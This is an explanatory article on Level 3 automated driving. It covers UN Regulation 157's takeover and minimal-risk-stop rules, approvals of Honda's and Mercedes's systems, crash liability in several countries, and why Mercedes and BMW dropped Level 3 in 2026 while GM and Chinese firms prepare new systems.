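Under the rule, an emergency is a collision risk that the car can't avoid without braking harder than 5 m/s². The car must then brake as hard as necessary, and may also swerve. Originally it had to stay within its lane when swerving, but since 2023 it may cross the lane marking if its sensors cover enough of the surroundings. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving.

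The requirement for vehicles that cut in shows how precise the regulation can be. The car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that moves into its lane if the time left before a collision is more than

v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed between the two. The first term is the time margin a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the system's delay. If the commuter's car is doing 60 km/h and another cuts in at 40 km/h, v is 5.6 m/s and the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it intruded into the lane.

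If a vehicle cuts in more sharply than that, the regulation allows for the possibility that the car can't avoid a crash. But the system must not switch itself off because a crash is coming. A carmaker therefore can't design a car to hand control to the driver half a second before impact and then blame the driver for the crash.

J3016 requires a Level 3 system to give up control immediately when the driver asks for it. The UN rule lets the system keep control briefly if it is in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre or if the driver's steering would cause a collision, because a startled driver could turn a near miss into a crash.

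### Checking that the driver is available

The car must make a takeover request if the driver leaves her seat for more than one second or unfastens her seat belt. It must also keep checking that she could take over, based on at least two separate signs from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver can reach.

Without two such signs, the car must warn her at once. If it is still warning her 15 seconds later, it must make a takeover request. If a carmaker used all of this time, a driver could sleep for 55 seconds before the car began to stop: 30 until the last signs expired, 15 of warning and 10 after the request. At 60 km/h the car would travel more than 900 metres in that time. Carmakers can choose shorter intervals for the first two steps, and must justify their choices to the approval authority.

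When the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request to take over, the car hands over control only if it confirms that she is attentive, meaning that her gaze or head is directed at the road or the mirrors. This should catch someone who grabs the wheel before she is fully awake. The driver can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough while holding the wheel.

### One unanswered request, second by second

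Suppose the commuter is watching her film at 60 km/h when the car detects roadworks ahead. The regulation classes these as an unplanned event, so the car must immediately ask her to take over, but she does nothing. The distances below assume that the car holds its speed until it starts braking to a stop, though the rule allows it to slow down earlier.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
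|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops the film on its built-in screen, shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and adds a sound, a vibration or both | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more urgent, with a physical signal such as a vibration | 67 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Changes the signal again, switches on the hazard lights and begins to brake | 167 m |
| About 14 s | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | About 200 m |
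| Afterwards | Switches the system off and leaves the hazard lights on | |

The rule requires carmakers to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The driver can take over at any point. If the car stops by itself, she can't use the system again until she has restarted the car. According to Mercedes-Benz (2023), a car using Drive Pilot also calls the emergency services and unlocks its doors so that first responders can reach her.

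The film stops only if it is playing on the car's own screen. A driver holding a newspaper or a phone still has that distraction, and holding a device was among the factors that slowed takeovers most in the experiments.

For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car has to issue a takeover request early enough to stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond. This requires about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 525 metres at 130 km/h.

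The ten seconds do not apply to a severe failure, such as a loss of power, failing brakes or a burst tyre. The car may then begin stopping immediately. It may also no longer be able to meet all the regulation's requirements, in which case it need only aim for a safe handover.

### How close this comes to Level 4

J3016 leaves the automatic stop optional at Level 3, but Regulation 157 makes it compulsory. Regulators evidently did not want safety to depend on the handover alone. A car that stops by itself can handle slow or unresponsive drivers, even if no one knows how common they are.

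An approved Level 3 car can therefore stop by itself, which is part of what defines Level 4. But it still needs a driver who is ready to take over, and it issues a takeover request one second after she leaves her seat. After the stop, a human has to restart the car and drive it away. Its designers may also treat the stop as a last resort, while designers of a Level 4 car can't.

Regulators also changed where the car must stop. Under the original rule, it always stopped in its own lane. The 2023 text requires cars that can change lanes to stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, such as on a hard shoulder or in a refuge area. Cars that can't change lanes may still stop in their own lane, but only if their top speed with the system on is 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *Revised consolidated proposal for a 01 series of amendments* lists lane changes above 60 km/h among the open issues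 that a working group discussed before May 2022.

Stopping in the lane is probably tolerable in a dense jam, where the vehicles behind are slow and close enough to see the hazard lights. It becomes more dangerous as the jam clears. A driver who comes up behind at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 120 metres to stop. She may not have that much room if she is following a lorry that hides the stationary car and then changes lanes. Victor and colleagues staged a very similar situation on their test track. It is unknown how often an automatic stop on a real motorway would cause a collision.

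Newer rules rely even less on the driver. In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving that also covers cars without driver controls (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Carmakers will have to run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring how their cars perform on the road. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a UN official told AFP that he expected January 2027, according to CTV News.

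Regulation 157 will remain, though GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt systems approved under the new regulation from it. Under another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a car with too little time for a handover would bring itself to a safe state without attempting one.

### Who approved what

Japan approved the first Level 3 car, the Honda Legend, without relying on UN Regulation 157. Its transport ministry gave the car its type designation on 11 November 2020, according to Honda (2020), more than two months before the regulation took effect. Honda's function, called Traffic Jam Pilot like Audi's, drove the car in congested expressway traffic. It worked at up to 50 km/h, according to Autocar Professional's *Honda gets green signal for mass production of Level 3 autonomous cars* (2020).

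Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, the KBA, approved Drive Pilot for the S-Class and the electric EQS in December 2021. DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* reports that Mercedes planned to offer it in the United States and China once their laws allowed. The United States has no type approval, so Mercedes had to satisfy individual states.

| Date | Place and system | Top speed | Main conditions |
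|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Japan, Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 50 km/h | Congested expressways |
| December 2021 | Germany, Drive Pilot | 60 km/h | Motorways, a vehicle ahead, good conditions, no roadworks |
| January 2023 | Nevada, Drive Pilot | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Suitable motorway sections, dense traffic |
| June 2023 | California, Drive Pilot | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Designated highways, daylight, no construction zones, no heavy rain or fog |
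| December 2024 | Germany, Drive Pilot | 95 km/h | Motorways, right-hand lane, a vehicle ahead, daylight, good weather |

The first German approval allowed drivers to use Drive Pilot only when the car was travelling at 60 km/h or less, whatever the road's speed limit. A driver could use it on a motorway with no speed limit if a traffic jam slowed her down enough, but she could not use it past roadworks. The 60 km/h limit puzzled even a specialist, Peter Ladkin. In *Mercedes and Autonomous Driving* (Ladkin, 2021), a post to a mailing list on system safety, he could not see how the approval would cover many motorways, since the only 60 km/h limits he knew of were in narrow lanes past roadworks.

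California's permit was the most explicit about where the system could not be used. California DMV (2023) excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and any other weather that would impair the system. The permit covered highways in five regions, including the Bay Area and Los Angeles, and Interstate 15 towards Nevada. Owners had to watch a video on how to use Drive Pilot before Mercedes would activate it.

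### Drive Pilot's conditions, and which of them changed

Each of Drive Pilot's conditions made the car's task easier. The car used a detailed digital map and a special positioning system to identify its lane and locate itself to within a few centimetres, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). A vehicle ahead gave it something to follow and usually meant the lane was clear. Daylight and dry weather helped its cameras. A sensor in the wheel well measured how wet the road was, and microphones were used to detect sirens.

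Mercedes also duplicated the steering, the brakes and the electrical system so the car could keep driving during the handover if one of them failed.

The biggest change came in Germany in December 2024, when the KBA approved speeds up to 95 km/h. Drivers could now use Drive Pilot in flowing traffic as well as in jams, on all 13,191 km of the motorway network. But the car had to stay in the right-hand lane and follow another vehicle, according to *Mercedes-Benz*, a trade report on the planned upgrade. In practice, this would often have meant following a lorry. The right-hand lane is next to the hard shoulder, which suits the requirement that faster cars be able to change lanes before stopping. However, Mercedes's announcement mentions only a controlled stop with hazard lights.

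The increase came through a software update that was free for existing owners and required no new parts. It did not apply in the United States, where the limit remained 40 mph. The new top speed was still below the maximum the rule allowed, and Mercedes was aiming for 130 km/h by the end of the decade.

Roadworks were the other condition to change. In June 2025 a software update made Drive Pilot available in "certain construction zones" in the United States, according to Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025), a notice to dealers covering 114 cars. California's 2023 permit had excluded construction zones, so Mercedes would have needed the state to amend it before drivers could use Drive Pilot in them in California. The requirements for daylight and good weather stayed in place.

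### Evidence for a dispute after a crash

Because the car and driver take turns driving, crash investigators first have to find out which was in control. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs each time the system switches on or off and why, each takeover request and its cause, each emergency manoeuvre, each automatic stop, and any detected collision or severe failure. Each entry includes the date, the time and the software version. The data must survive a serious impact and resist tampering.

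This record can usually show whether a takeover request came before the crash and whether the driver had taken over. Its clock needs to be accurate only to within one second, so it may not settle whether the driver had eight seconds to respond or ten. It also can't show what the driver understood when taking the wheel. National law, not the regulation, determines who pays for a crash.

### Who answers for a crash in Germany?

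In Germany, an injured person can claim against the car's registered keeper without proving that anyone was at fault, whether a human or the system was driving. The keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act doubled the keeper's maximum liability for harm caused by automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. If a defect in the system caused the crash, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer under product liability law.

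The driver can be held liable separately, and German law presumes that she was at fault unless she can show otherwise. If the system was driving and had issued no takeover request, she can cite her right to look away, provided she was using the system as intended and there was no obvious sign that she needed to take over.

After a takeover request, the driver must take over "without delay", but the Act does not say how many seconds that allows. Under the UN rule, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop, but this does not entitle the driver to spend that time finishing an email. If the car crashes in the eighth second, the manufacturer may have to explain why the system failed while it was still supposed to be driving, and the driver may have to explain why she had not taken over. A court could find both at fault.

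Once the driver has taken over, she is liable like any other driver, although she can argue that the car returned control in a situation no driver could have recovered from. If she ignores a request to take over and another vehicle hits her stationary car, she will probably bear some of the blame, unless she was ill.

### California and Britain

California has no comparable rule for dividing blame at Level 3, so courts would mostly have to apply ordinary negligence and product liability law. The state's Vehicle Code treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator even while the system drives, but that doesn't make her negligent for looking away from the road when the system is designed to allow it. If the system drove badly before requesting a takeover, an injured person would therefore have a better case against Mercedes than against the driver. After a request, a jury might have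 to decide whether the driver responded reasonably and whether the warning was adequate.

The California DMV also required Mercedes to show insurance or a bond of $5 million. This makes it more likely that a crash victim with a valid claim gets paid, but it doesn't determine who was at fault.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility most clearly. It calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge" and protects her from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised system is in control. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the system behaves. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insuring the car.

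The user's legal protection continues during a takeover request until she takes control or the time allowed for the takeover runs out. After that, the law treats her as the driver, even if she has not touched the wheel. The car must still respond safely if she fails to take over, so the manufacturer's duties continue after her protection ends.

Compensation, unlike prosecution, falls under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then claim against whoever was responsible. Under the Act, a car is driving itself if no individual controls it or needs to monitor it, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* from the VCA, Britain's approval authority. The VCA expects cars approved under Regulation 157 for use in Britain to meet this test,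 but decides case by case.

Britain's rules are the easiest for a driver to understand, but they were never tested in practice with Drive Pilot. Mercedes did not sell Drive Pilot there, and the government planned to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into effect only in the second half of 2027.

### What Mercedes said about responsibility

Mercedes did not promise to pay for crashes in its June 2023 announcement of approval in California or in its December 2024 approval announcement, though press reports from 2022 onwards often credited it with accepting legal responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot was on. In the December 2024 announcement, the company said that the driver may legally watch television, read a newspaper or work while the system drives, and added in a footnote that "a driver is still required".

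Mercedes-Benz (2023) lists the driving levels in its slides under a heading that describes the distinction between them as "technological", and the Level 3 entry does not mention who is liable.

Even an explicit promise to accept liability would have done less than the headlines suggested. A carmaker can agree to compensate victims or repay an insurer, as Audi said it would in 2017, but it cannot release a German driver from the duty to take over without delay, or decide for a court whether the driver did so.

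## Why did Mercedes and BMW withdraw Level 3 in 2026 while others prepare it?

Mercedes and BMW withdrew Level 3 because too few customers would pay for it. Their systems needed expensive hardware and worked only in limited conditions, while cheaper Level 2 systems worked on far more roads. General Motors, several companies in China and Mercedes itself are now preparing new Level 3 systems, mostly for motorway speeds. Level 3 would be more useful at higher speeds, but handing control back to the driver would be harder.

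### What first-time users thought of Drive Pilot

Schwindt-Drews and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt tested Drive Pilot in rush-hour traffic on the A60 motorway with 30 people who had never used a Level 3 system. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust in the system rose from 4.84 before the drive to 6.12 after it, and their intention to use such a car rose from 5.60 to 6.03. All 30 said they had felt safe, though ten needed a short time to get used to the car. Twenty-eight called the function practical or even comfortable.

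Participants also complained that the low speed and the early switch-off before roadworks were too restrictive for regular use. When the system would not activate and the car displayed "Road section unsuitable", they did not understand what was wrong with the road.

Nine of the 30 could not stop paying attention to the driving because they believed they had to monitor the system. They expected this to change with practice, and the L3Pilot drivers' behaviour suggests it would. Until then, an owner who keeps watching the road gets little more from Level 3 than from Level 2.

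According to the study's abstract, the system was as demanding as manual driving, but only four of the 30 participants said this in the interviews. These four found it just as strenuous because they were monitoring both the system and their surroundings.

After using Drive Pilot, some participants also let go of the steering wheel while the car's Level 2 system was driving, as if Level 3 were on, until the car warned them. The researchers could not tell whether these drivers had confused the two systems or overestimated the Level 2 one. Five participants themselves mentioned the danger of such confusion.

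The study covers only a first encounter with Drive Pilot. The participants came from the university's volunteer pool. Most were fairly young and interested in technology, and they did not have to pay for the system. It had no comparison group, so some of the rise in trust may reflect a pleasant drive in a luxury car. The results show that Drive Pilot made a good first impression, but not that people would renew a subscription after a year.

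### Mercedes and BMW withdraw their systems

In January 2026 Mercedes confirmed that the facelifted S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. In *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Dnistran calls this a pause and says it was unclear what would happen to existing users. Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company didn't want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers. He expected a more useful one within two or three years.

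Mercedes also told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the rules in the United States, where it had to get Level 3 approved state by state. State-by-state approval can't explain the withdrawal in Germany, where Drive Pilot already worked on the whole motorway network. According to heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, few customers would pay several thousand euros extra for such modest abilities, even in this class of car. heise also says that Mercedes has not set a date for Level 3's return, and that this generation of the S-Class will almost certainly not get it.

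BMW had launched its system, Personal Pilot L3, in the 7 Series in March 2024. It cost €6,000, was available only in Germany and drove the car at up to 60 km/h on motorways, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. Unlike Drive Pilot, it worked in the dark, but BMWBlog reports that it did not work in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C.

In February 2026 the German magazine Automobilwoche reported that BMW would drop its Level 3 system from the facelifted 7 Series. BMW's reasons, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, were limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, confirmed the decision in March, saying demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable". He said BMW would return to higher levels of automation once it had a workable business model.

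The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, concluded in May 2026 that nobody had introduced Level 3 in Germany on a significant scale. It gives high system costs and low demand as the reasons for the withdrawals.

Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, had already paused its Level 3 programme, AutoDrive. S&P Global's *Stellantis pauses AutoDrive Level 3 program amid high costs and limited demand*, which summarises an August 2025 Reuters report, attributes the pause to high costs, technical challenges and limited demand. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but their account matches what BMW later said openly.

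None of these companies blamed a crash or drivers' failure to take over. S&P Global (2026) gives more weight to liability, arguing that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. German law is less clear-cut. Neither Mueller nor Post cited liability as a reason, though companies rarely discuss legal worries in public.

### Why the hardware was expensive

A Level 2 car can rely on its driver to take over at once if the power steering fails, so it doesn't need the duplicated steering, brakes and power supply that Drive Pilot had. Mercedes-Benz (2023) also lists a lidar and a rear-window camera among Drive Pilot's extra equipment, and the company had to keep the car's detailed map up to date.

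Neither Mercedes nor BMW has published what this equipment cost per car. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* singles out the lidar as expensive. Developing and testing the system was probably expensive too, and the companies had few customers to spread that cost across.

Few cars in the United States had Drive Pilot. Mercedes began selling it there in December 2023, and by the following April had sold one car equipped with it in California, according to state records cited by Fortune (2024). If the owners of all 114 cars covered by Mercedes-Benz USA's 2025 software update paid $2,500 a year, Mercedes would receive $285,000 a year, enough to employ only a few engineers.

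Dnistran reports that Mercedes also ended its contract with Luminar, a lidar supplier, in 2024 because Luminar had not met the terms, and that Luminar has since gone bankrupt. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* includes supplier changes among the reasons for the pause. But Mercedes obtained approval for the faster German version in December 2024 and prepared to sell it, so losing Luminar did not immediately end Drive Pilot.

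### What replaced Level 3

Both companies now offer more capable Level 2 systems instead. BMW's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, and can change lanes after the driver confirms with a glance. In towns, it can stop at red lights. It costs €1,450 in the iX3, an electric SUV, and BMW can offer it in 60 countries because the system is approved under the UN rules for driver assistance, according to electrive.

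Mercedes's replacement for Drive Pilot, MB.Drive Assist Pro, steers the car through city streets to its destination while the driver watches the road and keeps her hands on the wheel. It costs $3,950 for three years in the new CLA saloon (McDee, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech*), or about $1,300 a year, roughly half the fee for Drive Pilot.

| System | What the driver may do | Where it works | Price |
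|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, Germany (Level 3) | Look away | Motorways up to 95 km/h, in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle | From €5,950 |
| Drive Pilot, US (Level 3) | Look away | Certain highways in two states, up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | From $2,500 a year |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 (Level 3) | Look away | German motorways up to 60 km/h | €6,000 at launch |
| BMW Motorway & City Assistant (Level 2) | Take hands off on motorways, eyes on the road | Motorways up to 130 km/h, with some help in towns | €1,450 |
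| MB.Drive Assist Pro, US (Level 2) | Keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road | City streets and highways | $3,950 for three years |

Mercedes is also adding hands-free motorway driving. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that it will work at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) on approved roads. Selected customers in California can try it from December 2026, and Mercedes plans to offer it elsewhere in the country in spring 2027. According to Autohaus' *Autonom bis 130 km/h auf der Autobahn*, Mercedes plans to allow hands-free driving in Germany at up to 130 km/h, again with an attentive driver.

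Level 2 systems are easier to sell, but drivers have to supervise the car again. In the IIHS and AAA trials, drivers supervised these systems less closely within weeks. Some buyers who already glance at their phones in a Level 2 car may also see little reason to pay extra for permission to look away. This would reduce demand for Level 3, though nobody seems to have measured how many buyers think this way.

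### How narrow conditions limit the benefit

Drive Pilot's restrictions made the driving and the handover easier, but each one also reduced the time an owner could spend on something else. To relax them, Mercedes would have to make the car handle harder situations, which would require more development and perhaps more hardware.

The cost per hour of use shows how this affected buyers. Dnistran gives the American fee as $2,500 a year, and Automotive News Europe's *Mercedes to launch Level 3 automated driving tech in California and Nevada* (2023) confirms that price for the first year of the annual subscription. If the commuter pays this and makes 200 trips a year, each with five activations of 3.2 minutes, as in the Darmstadt study, the fee buys about 53 hours of use, at about $47 an hour.

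1. Five activations of 3.2 minutes give her 16 minutes per trip.
2. Over 200 trips, that is 3,200 minutes, or about 53 hours a year.
3. Dividing $2,500 by 53.3 hours gives about $47 an hour.

This excludes the price of the extra hardware, which Dnistran says American buyers had to order with the car. The result also depends heavily on how much slow traffic she meets.

| Use in a year | Hours with the system on | Fee per hour |
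|---|---|---|
| 200 trips, five activations of 3.2 minutes | 53 | $47 |
| 100 trips, five activations of 3.2 minutes | 27 | $94 |
| 200 trips, two activations of 3.2 minutes | 21 | $117 |
| 200 trips, one activation of 28 minutes | 93 | $27 |

The basic example probably overstates how much an ordinary commuter could use the system. The Darmstadt participants drove at rush hour on a course that passed the same stretch of motorway at least twice to give them chances to use it, while an ordinary commuter passes each traffic jam once. Commuters also can't use Drive Pilot before sunrise or after sunset, which rules out many winter commutes.

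The price per hour was somewhat lower in Europe, where Fortune reported that Drive Pilot packages cost between €5,000 and €7,000 for three years. At €5,950, the same 53 hours a year would cost about €37 an hour.

An S-Class buyer may be willing to pay $47 for an hour of free time, but Drive Pilot split that hour into about 19 periods of roughly three minutes each. That is long enough to answer a message but hardly long enough to write a report. If the driver needs 30 seconds to settle into a film each time and ten seconds to take over again, she loses over a fifth of the hour, and the price of a usable hour rises to $59. S&P Global also mentions regular deactivation as one reason the systems disappointed customers.

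The faster German version eased this problem, but on an open motorway it could leave the commuter stuck behind a lorry. If the lorry is doing 80 km/h, a 30 km stretch takes her more than 22 minutes, almost nine minutes longer than at 130 km/h. She can watch a film on the way, whereas BMW's Level 2 system would let her travel at 130 km/h but require her to watch the road.

Dnistran partly blames regulation for Drive Pilot's limits. State approvals did restrict the system in the United States, but German rules already allowed 130 km/h, so they alone did not hold Drive Pilot at 95 km/h there.

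The low sales do not prove that demand for Level 3 is weak, because Mercedes and BMW sold it only in expensive cars, and the EQS itself sold worse than Mercedes had hoped. Nobody has yet tested demand for a cheap Level 3 system that works at full motorway speed.

### Have Level 3 cars been safe?

There is too little evidence to tell. US carmakers must report certain crashes involving automated cars. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, analyses 1,493 of these crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Only four involved vehicles that the agency classed as Level 3 prototypes, a term that suggests test vehicles rather than customers' cars. Espeland makes no claim about safety and does not say how far these vehicles had driven.

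Mercedes said in 2023 that there had been no accidents in Germany since Drive Pilot went on sale, according to *Mercedes benz drive pilot autonomous level 3 test*, a repost of an article from The Verge. The claim is encouraging, but it comes from the manufacturer and doesn't include the distance driven.

With so few cars, even a crash-free year would not show that Drive Pilot was safer than an ordinary driver. If all 114 American owners used it for 53 hours a year, always at its top speed of 64 km/h, they would cover about 390,000 km in total. By a statistical rule of thumb, a system with no crashes over a given distance could still plausibly have a true rate as high as three crashes in that distance. Here that would be one crash every 130,000 km, or one every ten years for someone who drives 13,000 km a year.

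### Who is preparing Level 3 now?

General Motors plans to launch an eyes-off version of its Super Cruise system in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that hundreds of volunteers have driven real GM cars inside a simulator that surrounds them with a projected road. Before the volunteers take over the driving, the researchers have them play the phone game Candy Crush to absorb their attention. GM records where they look, how stressed they are and how many seconds they need to take full control.

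GM also wants to avoid unnecessary takeovers. Maureen August, a senior manager in its research department, said that drivers who feel comfortable should let a capable car continue. Unnecessary takeovers would reduce the automated driving time that customers pay for, and the behaviour of the Dutch driving assessors suggests that cautious drivers could often take over when they don't need to.

The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder that several companies are aiming for 2028 with systems that work at highway speed on a wider variety of roads. Ford plans one for that year. Abuelsamid expects customers to be more willing to pay once they can take their eyes off the road, because only then does the car free up their time. He may be right, but Mercedes and BMW already offered eyes-off driving and found few buyers, so how much time the car frees up probably matters more than the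 eyes-off feature itself.

Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). According to WardsAuto, it intends to build on the computer and sensors of its Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, and add duplicated steering, braking and power supplies. WardsAuto also says MB.Drive Assist Pro already has a lidar, but Dnistran lists only cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. If Dnistran is right, Mercedes may have to add a lidar too, since it called lidar essential for Level 3 in December 2024.

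### China's permits

China has moved in the opposite direction from Germany. In December 2025, just before Mercedes withdrew, China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models, including a version of the Arcfox AlphaS from state-owned carmaker BAIC. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), a fleet of the Arcfox cars began driving in January 2026 on designated routes, including the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport, and had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October.

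These approvals were conditional and began a pilot programme, so they do not yet show that Chinese drivers will buy Level 3. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reports that the ministry is working on a second batch. In August the ministry also released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Carmakers in China therefore have national requirements to design for, which Audi lacked in 2017.

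Other companies have permits only for testing. Volkswagen announced in October 2026 that it had begun Level 3 tests on public roads in Hefei, in eastern China, and wants the technology ready by 2027 (Xinhua, *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China*, 2026). The permit does not allow it to sell Level 3 cars, and it has not said how many cars it is testing or on which roads (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026).

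TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Chinese carmaker BYD could test Level 3 driving at twice the top speed of BMW's system. Another Chinese carmaker, Changan, plans to mass-produce Level 3 cars in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026).

S&P Global reports that China prohibits hands-free driving even at Level 3, a rule that could make Level 3 much less attractive. If this rule still applies when the cars go on sale, drivers could look away from the road but could not easily type or hold a book. Level 3 also faces strong competition in China from Level 2, which 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars there had by July 2026.

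### What would have to differ this time?

The new systems would have to work for most of a motorway journey. If the commuter could look away for 30 uninterrupted minutes on each of 200 trips a year, she would get 100 hours, and a $2,500 fee would come to $25 an hour. Half an hour is also long enough to do some work or watch an episode of a series. To give her that time, the car has to handle ordinary motorway speeds, and preferably darkness, rain and roadworks.

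Costs would have to fall as well. Mercedes's plan to share most of the hardware with a Level 2 system should help, because buyers who never pay for Level 3 would cover part of the cost. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors, more powerful computers and better AI development tools to make later Level 3 programmes more viable. It still forecasts that advanced Level 2 systems will spread much faster than Level 3 between 2026 and 2030.

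Carmakers would also need permission to sell the same system in more places. The German parliament's research service says studies and industry statements point to the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the biggest obstacle, because carmakers can't sell enough cars in Germany alone. In the United States, companies still seek approval state by state, and Abuelsamid says it isn't yet clear where GM will be able to offer its system.

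Better sensors and wider approval would not remove the need for a handover. A driver who has worked undisturbed for half an hour will probably know less about the traffic than one who looked away for three minutes, and if takeover requests are rare, she will have had little practice responding to them. The L3Pilot drivers coped at motorway speed, but only in easy situations.

The car would therefore have to handle more of the difficult situations itself. The UN rules already go some way towards this by requiring faster cars to be able to change lanes before stopping. Carmakers could make the handover easier by bringing back Drive Pilot's restrictions, such as requiring daylight and a vehicle ahead, but customers would then lose much of the extra time the higher speed was meant to give them.

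## Are the driving levels steps that technology climbs in order?

Technology does not have to climb the levels in order. They rank systems by how much of the driving a human must still do, and a system's level is a poor guide to how hard it is to build or when it will go on sale. Driverless Level 4 taxis opened to the public in Phoenix nearly five months before Honda leased out the first Level 3 car. By 2026 Mercedes and BMW had gone from Level 3 back to Level 2.

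### What the number measures

SAE International assigns a level based on how the human and the car divide the driving and whether the system's operating conditions are limited. The level does not depend on the car's speed, the amount of traffic or the complexity of the junctions.

A tester can't determine a car's level by measuring the car, because the level depends on the manufacturer's design and its instructions to the user. Two cars could behave identically on the road and still have different levels if one maker relies on the driver to respond to a takeover request and the other does not.

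The same rule applies to prototypes, so a car designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Waymo (2020) reported that only 5 to 10 per cent of its rides that year had been fully driverless, yet J3016 puts the supervised rides at Level 4 too. This classification makes sense as a description of the design, but it is misleading about the risk because someone still has to supervise the car.

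### How close Level 3 is to Level 4

A Level 3 car has to drive unaided until the driver takes over, so it needs most of the same engineering as a Level 4 car built for the same conditions. In SAE International's example, a system for slow, dense motorway traffic could be either level, depending on whether it ever relies on the driver to take over. Its sensors, software and top speed could be the same either way.

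Honda's Level 3 system shows how small the gap between levels can be. If the driver ignored the takeover requests, the car sounded its horn, switched on its hazard lights and slowed down. It could change lanes to reach the hard shoulder, but in some situations it would stop without changing lanes. Honda (2021) says it simulated about 10 million traffic situations and drove test cars about 1.3 million km on expressways before the launch.

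Level 3 needs some equipment that a robotaxi doesn't, such as a camera to check on the driver and increasingly urgent warnings. But a robotaxi has to complete whole journeys through a city, which is far harder than following a queue on a motorway. Building a Level 3 traffic-jam system therefore brings a company close to a Level 4 traffic-jam system, but not very close to a robotaxi like Waymo's.

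### A higher number on a more limited machine

Mercedes's two American systems show that a higher level doesn't always mean a more capable system. Drive Pilot, at Level 3, was limited to slow highway traffic in two states and, according to Dnistran, needed readable lane markings. Its Level 2 replacement can drive on city streets, and WardsAuto reports that Mercedes planned to launch it nationwide in 2026. In Germany, it was due from the end of the year, starting in selected cities, according to S&P Global's *Mercedes-Benz to roll out MB. DRIVE ASSIST PRO urban driving system*.

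The Level 2 system handles more kinds of situation than Drive Pilot, but that doesn't make it simply better, because it needs a driver to catch its mistakes. Drive Pilot had a much easier task but had to get it right with nobody watching.

Some invented figures illustrate how much these two abilities can differ. Suppose a driver has to correct a city system once every 500 km. A commuter who drives 10,000 km a year would correct it 20 times, or about once every two and a half weeks, and would probably be impressed. If she watched films instead, the car would make those 20 mistakes with nobody to catch them. A traffic-jam system that makes such a mistake once in a million kilometres works in far fewer situations, but she can reasonably look away from the road while it drives.

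A carmaker can improve a Level 2 system for years, enabling it to handle roundabouts, car parks and left turns, without getting much closer to Level 3. To reach Level 3, it would have to make the system far more reliable in at least one setting, and the obvious place to start is an easy stretch of road.

### The order in which the levels arrived

| Date | Event | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | General Motors launches Super Cruise, the first hands-free system; hands-on systems are already on sale | 2 |
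| Summer 2019 | Waymo begins carrying a few hundred selected customers near Phoenix without safety drivers | 4 |
| 8 October 2020 | Waymo opens its driverless service to the public in Phoenix | 4 |
| 11 November 2020 | Honda announces Japanese approval for its traffic-jam system | 3 |
| 5 March 2021 | Honda begins leasing cars with the system | 3 |
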